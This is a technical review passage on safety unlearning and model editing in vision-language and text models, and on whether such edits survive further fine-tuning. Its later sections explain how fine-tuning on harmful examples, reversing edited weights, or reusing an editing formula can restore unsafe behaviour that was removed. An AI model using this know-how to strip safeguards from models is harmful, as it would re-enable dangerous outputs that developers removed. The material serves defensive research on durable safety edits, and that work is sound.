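A developer can also use adversarial inputs during training instead of waiting until the final test. *AUVIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this to make LLaVA-1.5 stop recognising a chosen public figure. It alternates between a small generator, which alters training photographs so that the model recognises the person more strongly, and the model itself, which learns to suppress that recognition. The generator adapts as the model changes, so training does not rely on a fixed set of adversarial pictures.

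The model minimises a loss with three terms:

L = L_forget + λ L_preserve + β L_consistent

L_forget suppresses the target's name, L_preserve preserves the model's ability to recognise similar people, and L_consistent keeps its answers similar for altered and unaltered pictures. λ and β set the balance among the three.

The second term addresses a side effect of simpler methods, which can also stop the model recognising people other than the target. When the researchers used gradient ascent to make a model forget Donald Trump, the share of his pictures it recognised fell from 93% to 3%. Recognition also fell to 11% for Joe Biden and 23% for Boris Johnson, but much less for Taylor Swift. To prevent this, AUVIC selects people whose names have similar vectors to the target's and trains the model to keep recognising them.

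Chen and colleagues report that their method makes a model forget a chosen person more effectively than earlier methods, with little damage to what it knows about other people. Their benchmark, VCUBench, uses photographs of individuals and groups to measure whether the model forgets the right person. It does not test the model on pictures that an attacker has altered, so good scores do not show that the adversarial training made the model more robust.

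AUVIC targets what a model recognises, not whether it complies with harmful requests. It changes only the vision encoder, so a typed request for dangerous instructions would get the same answer as before. To adapt the method to prevent compliance, a developer would have to generate pictures that elicit harmful answers. Covering typed requests would also require training the language model.

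## Whether an edit survives further fine-tuning

Unlike adversarial inputs, fine-tuning changes the edited weights, so it could bring back the removed behaviour. Researchers call this relearning. It could happen when a hospital trains an edited model on its own scans and reports, or when an attacker trains it on harmful answers. Much of the detailed evidence comes from text-only models that were trained to unlearn content, so applying it to edited VLMs requires some inference.

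### Measuring what comes back

A relearning test measures the same behaviour in the original model, after the edit, and after further training. The share of the edit's effect that is lost is:

share lost = (after tuning − after edit) / (before edit − after edit), ignoring signs

In an invented case, a model answers 60% of harmful requests unsafely before an edit, 5% after it, and 38% after someone fine-tunes it on harmless customer-service conversations. The edit lowered the unsafe rate by 55 percentage points and fine-tuning raised it by 33, so 60% of the reduction was lost.

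Fine-tuning on harmful data tests whether an edit can be deliberately reversed, while fine-tuning on harmless data, related to the removed content or not, tests whether the edit can be lost by accident. If the data contain the removed content, the test also needs a control model that never knew it, because the edited model may be learning the content afresh. Suppose training on harmful answers raises the edited model's rate of harmful answers from 5% to 50%, and the same training raises the control's rate from 5% to 20%. New learning could then explain 15 of the 45 points. The other 30 are better evidence of recovery, and they amount to 55% of the original reduction.

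Such a control model is easy to train when the content concerns invented people, but rarely practical when a large VLM learned the content from the web. Deeb and Roger used a more practical control for text-only models. They made a model unlearn a set of independent facts, retrained it on some of them, and tested it on the others. Because the facts were independent, the retraining could not teach the model the test answers, so a rise in the score meant that the old knowledge was still there.

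Refusal needs a different control, the unedited model given the same fine-tuning, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusal even in an unedited model. If the unedited model in the invented example went from 60% to 75% after the same customer-service training, some of the edited model's rise would reflect a general loss of refusal. Another check is whether the edited model can still learn an unrelated task, because a model that has become hard to train will also relearn little of the unsafe behaviour.

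### Tests on vision-language models

These measurements are missing for several of the main edits. The paper that introduced UWM, the sign-reversal edit for CLIP, reports no tests after further training. Wang and colleagues tested EVA against new attacks and new categories of harm, but they did not fine-tune the edited models, merge them with others or quantise them (store their weights at lower precision). Sun and colleagues list twelve additional experiments for Steer2Edit, none of which covers these changes. They describe the edited model as compatible with existing training systems, so people can fine-tune it, but the edit may not last.

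The omission is easier to understand for EVA, because Wang and colleagues designed it to defend against users who can only send inputs. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *POPS* that further tuning could recover much of the information that VLMs had supposedly unlearned through other methods.

### Suppressed or erased

Research on text-only models gives more detail on when forgetting lasts. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) sort the outcomes of unlearning by whether performance on the retain set also collapses, which they call catastrophic forgetting, and by whether brief retraining restores the forgotten content. The ideal is forgetting that is irreversible but not catastrophic.

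Researchers made the model Yi-6B unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over a long series of requests, then briefly retrained it on as much data as the requests had covered. The table shows accuracy on the forgotten and retained text. The retraining used the forget set itself for the first three methods, but other data for WAGLE, which updates only the weights most influential for the forgotten content.

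| Unlearning method | Forgotten, after unlearning | Forgotten, after relearning | Retained, after unlearning | Retained, after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| Gradient ascent, rate ten times higher | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Negative preference optimisation, higher rate | 37.8% | 57.0% | 37.9% | 45.6% |
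| WAGLE, relearning from retained text | 37.8% | 46.9% | 55.9% | 58.3% |
| WAGLE, relearning from unrelated text | 27.8% | 31.5% | 51.4% | 53.5% |

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, gradient ascent at a low learning rate appeared to severely damage the model, but brief retraining fully restored it. At a higher rate, both the forgetting and the damage to the rest of the model lasted. In their main experiments, they never saw forgetting that was both lasting and confined to its target, and retraining on a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

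This nearly shows that enough further training restores the removed content whichever method was used, although models that the unlearning had ruined did not recover within the training allowed. The test also does not control for new learning, because the researchers retrained models from the first three methods on the same text they used to measure forgetting. Accuracy reached 80.8%, above the original 78.9%, which suggests that some of the gain was new learning. Xu and colleagues propose that unlearning followed by relearning sharpens the model's representations, but extra training on the test material is a simpler explanation.

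WAGLE lost only 22% of its effect after fine-tuning on retained text, and 7% after fine-tuning on unrelated text. The researchers call this seemingly irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting, though accuracy on retained text still fell by 10 to 14 points. In their other experiments, retained or unrelated text also restored less of the forgotten material than the forget set did, so the choice of data may explain much of WAGLE's apparent durability.

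To explain why content returns, Xu and colleagues compared each layer's activations before and after unlearning. A small change near the output can sharply alter which word the model predicts while leaving the earlier layers almost intact, so retraining has little to repair. They measured how far the average activations moved along the two main directions of the original model. With gradient ascent at the low rate, the average distance was 9.6 after unlearning and 2.1 after relearning, while at the high rate it was 133 and then 105. A large distance predicted that the content would not return, but the model was also ruined in this case, so a developer cannot simply aim for more movement.

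### Why some changes reverse faster than others

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the forget set through Llama-3.1-8B and ranked directions by how much the activations varied along them. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning mainly changed the activations along those directions, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that change. Changes along the minor directions were smaller but more resistant to relearning.

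Their explanation is that dominant directions carry features common to many examples, so almost any similar training data will push the model back along them. Under a simplified model of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction k is approximately:

1 − exp(−c σ_k² T)

Here σ_k² is the variance along the direction, T is the number of training steps and c is a constant. If cT is 0.03, a direction with a variance of 100 recovers 95% of its change, while one with a variance of 1 recovers 3%. With a hundred times as many steps, the minor direction would also recover 95% under this formula. Xiao and colleagues argue that this would not happen in practice, because the training signals along minor directions differ between examples and tend to cancel.

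Their remedy, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation and the strongest directions before computing the unlearning loss, so that training acts on the rest. They combined it with MLP Breaking, which changes MLP outputs until they no longer resemble the originals, and with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient. Following Deeb and Roger, they retrained each unlearned model on 80% of the material and tested it on the other 20%. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge.

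| Method | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP Breaking and MCU | 26.0% | 52.0% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

On cybersecurity, retraining undid 94% of the effect of MLP Breaking alone, 45% with CIR added, and 18% with both CIR and MCU. MCU helped little without CIR. Part of the combined version's advantage comes from its higher starting point (25.9% against 20.2%), and the difference in final accuracy is only 5.6 points. The combined version stayed within one point of the original accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

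A control supports the explanation. When the researchers removed the same number of middle-ranked or random directions instead of the strongest ones, cybersecurity accuracy after retraining was about 37%, similar to the result without MCU. But the method is sensitive to how it defines the strongest directions. Leaving out the average activation raised biology accuracy after retraining to 35.4%, which is worse than not using MCU.

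### Which weights later training can reach

A related explanation concerns individual weights. In a linear layer, the gradient for the weight W_ij, which joins input j to output i, is:

gradient of W_ij = x_j × δ_i

Here x_j is the activation of input j and δ_i is the error signal at output i. If the new training data never activate input j, the weight does not change. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) conclude that an edit should last longer if it changes weights that the forgotten content uses but ordinary content does not.

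They score each weight's importance for forgotten content as |W_ij| × f_j / r_j, where f_j and r_j are the sizes of input j's activation on the forget and retain sets. Reversing the fraction gives its importance for retained content. Their measure, the forget-retain alignment gap, compares these two patterns with the squared weight changes that an edit made:

gap = cos(forget importance, squared changes) − cos(retain importance, squared changes)

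A high gap means the edit concentrated on the right weights. Across 30 unlearned models, the gap had a correlation of −0.78 with the amount of recovery, compared with −0.36 for the total distance the weights moved. However, the gap is far better at separating sparse edits from edits that change most weights than at ranking methods that change most weights. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect a general difference between the two kinds of edit.

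As a remedy, the researchers set the weights with the best balance of scores to zero. They tested this on the TOFU benchmark, in which a model learns about invented authors and then has to forget some of them. The scores in the table measure how readily Llama-3.2-1B reproduces the answers it was meant to forget. The control never saw those answers. The stronger pruning ignores how important a weight is for retained content.

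| Method | After unlearning | Tuned on retained data | Tuned on forgotten data | Tuned on both | Utility after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.064 | 0.063 | 0.081 | 0.071 | 0.596 |
| Representation misdirection (RMU) | 0.105 | 0.412 | 0.420 | 0.742 | 0.561 |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0.126 | 0.215 | 0.197 | 0.331 | 0.487 |
| Pruning | 0.099 | 0.133 | 0.138 | 0.201 | 0.494 |
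| Stronger pruning | 0.055 | 0.079 | 0.071 | 0.104 | 0.384 |

The control model learned almost nothing about the forgotten authors from the same tuning, so the jump to 0.742 after RMU must come mostly from knowledge the model already had. Training on retained data alone also brought back much of what RMU had suppressed, even though that data did not contain the answers.

Pruned models recovered less of what had been removed than models edited with negative preference optimisation, at about the same utility. On the larger Llama-3.2-3B, pruning kept this advantage but had lower utility, at 0.555 against 0.663 for negative preference optimisation. On Qwen2.5-14B, the stronger pruning kept cybersecurity accuracy at 42% after tuning on retained data, but it had lowered the MMLU score from 79% to 67%.

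### Resisting relearning without resisting learning

Developers can also simulate a fine-tuning attack before they release a model, and train the model to keep unsafe content suppressed afterwards. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Not All Change Is Damage* that such training can make a model respond less to all fine-tuning. Some existing defences also train the model to keep its useful abilities, but they check those abilities without applying the simulated update, so a model that barely responds to any update could still pass. Comparing the updated model with a copy from before the update doesn't solve this, because it penalises useful learning as well as damage.

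Their method, update-matched unlearning (UMU), gives both models the same update. It fine-tunes a copy of the unlearned model on the forgotten answers and records the weight change Δ. It then adds Δ to the model under defence and to a frozen reference, and trains only a low-rank addition E to reduce:

L_forget(θ + E + Δ) + λ KL(reference at θ + Δ ‖ defended model at θ + E + Δ)

θ denotes the unlearned weights. The first term keeps the forgotten answers suppressed after the simulated attack. The second term compares the two models' predictions on retained data, so any change that Δ causes in both cancels out. Short trials on a new task then determine which version to release.

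Li and colleagues tested UMU on facts about real people that Llama-3.2-3B had learned in its original training. The table shows accuracy on the facts to be forgotten (the forget set) after each kind of tuning. When the tuning used part of the forget set, the test covered only the remaining facts. The last column gives accuracy after training on a new task, classifying news articles. The "earlier reference" version compares the model with a copy that has not received Δ.

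| Method | Unlearned | Tuned on 10% of forget set | Tuned on 30% | Tuned on harmless instructions | News task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.9% | – | – | – | 86.7% |
| Gradient difference | 0% | 48.1% | 54.8% | 33.3% | 80.9% |
| With earlier reference | 0% | 8.9% | 12.5% | 8.1% | 78.9% |
| With UMU | 0% | 11.1% | 13.6% | 9.9% | 84.8% |
| RMU | 0% | 52.6% | 75.5% | 14.3% | 78.1% |
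| RMU with UMU | 0% | 15.8% | 24.6% | 5.3% | 83.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 0% | 8.5% | 9.8% | 8.2% | 82.3% |

The version with the earlier reference resists relearning slightly better than UMU, but it learns the news task less well than the undefended model. It would have ranked first in a test that measured only relearning. Across three unlearning methods, two benchmarks and two models, UMU lowered recovery by an average of 9.9 points after harmless tuning and 28.8 points after tuning on a tenth of the forget set.

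Some of the recovery in accuracy after harmless tuning may come from guessing rather than regained knowledge. The questions are multiple-choice, so random guesses would sometimes be correct. An accuracy of zero therefore suggests that the unlearned model avoids the right answer, and accuracy could rise if tuning only stopped this avoidance.

Negative preference optimisation is an exception to the pattern of easy recovery. In the tests on invented authors, its score did not rise. But the method had also reduced accuracy on facts about real people, which the model was supposed to keep, from 89.2% to 56.3%. Its resistance may again be partly due to broader damage to the model.

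### Sign changes and low-rank rewrites

These results suggest how UWM and EVA might behave, but the argument in the next four paragraphs is inference, not measurement.

Brief fine-tuning is unlikely to undo UWM's sign changes one by one. In CLIP's text encoder, UWM selects large weights whose inputs and outputs are relatively more active on unsafe examples, much as Chen and colleagues' score does for forgotten content. Harmless data should therefore move those weights less than average. Reversing a weight's sign also takes it far from its old value. A weight changed from 0.02 to −0.02 has to move by 0.04 to return, but 1,000 steps of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.00001 could move it by only about 0.01.

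The behaviour could still return in other ways. The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that small changes elsewhere in a model can restore a function whose underlying representations are intact. UWM's selected weights also support ordinary captions, so harmless data do activate their inputs. CLIP's training objective is a further risk because it rewards matching every picture to its accurate caption. If a company's new data include even a few violent news photographs with accurate captions, fine-tuning will directly reward the associations that UWM weakened.

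For EVA, consider a training example whose key, the vector that enters the edited matrix, is k_b. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η changes the matrix by −η δ k_b^T. The output for a harmful key k_h then changes by:

−η δ (k_b · k_h)

If the key for the harmful word is nearly at right angles to the key for a harmless training example, training on that example barely changes the edited layer's output for the harmful word. EVA's formula favours directions that ordinary text seldom uses, which should help the edit survive. But the formula doesn't account for ordinary photographs, so further training on pictures may use the edited directions heavily.

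Changes to the rest of the model are a bigger threat to the edit. Fine-tuning can change earlier layers so that "hack" no longer produces the key that EVA edited. It can also change later layers so that the new value no longer leads to a refusal. EVA edits fairly early layers, so the refusal depends on many later ones. Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that a few steps of fine-tuning can undo safety training. If that happens through changes to those later layers, the refusals could disappear while EVA's rewritten matrix stays almost unchanged. A relearning test should therefore measure the model's answers as well as how far the edited weights have moved.

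### Accidental loss and deliberate reversal

The main risk for a company that adapts a model for its own work is that the unsafe behaviour returns without the company noticing. In the text results, the size of this risk varied greatly. After harmless instruction tuning, the gradient difference method lost over a third of its effect on facts about real people, but only about two points on invented authors. Training on news classification alone also raised the score for the invented authors by about three points.

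The company can fine-tune first and edit last, or repeat the edit after each round of tuning. This is easier with edits that need little compute, such as EVA, than with UMU, which has to repeat its rehearsal for every unlearned model. The company would have to retest safety and ordinary ability after every edit. It would also need to know that the original developer had edited the model, and it would need a calibration set of harmful examples.

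Someone who wants the behaviour back has much easier options. If the original weights are public, they can use those. If only the edited weights are available, they may be able to find the weights UWM selected and reverse them again. EVA's formula can link a harmful word to compliance as easily as to refusal, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that methods like theirs can remove safeguards. Fine-tuning on harmful examples requires no knowledge of the edit. In Li and colleagues' tests on invented authors, fine-tuning on a tenth of a 40-question forget set after RMU raised the score on the remaining questions from 14% to 88%. With UMU, the score reached only 52%, so UMU makes reversal harder but doesn't prevent it.

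A developer that offers fine-tuning as an online service is in a better position, because it keeps the weights and sees the training data. It can reject harmful examples, repeat the edit after the customer's training, and test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it.
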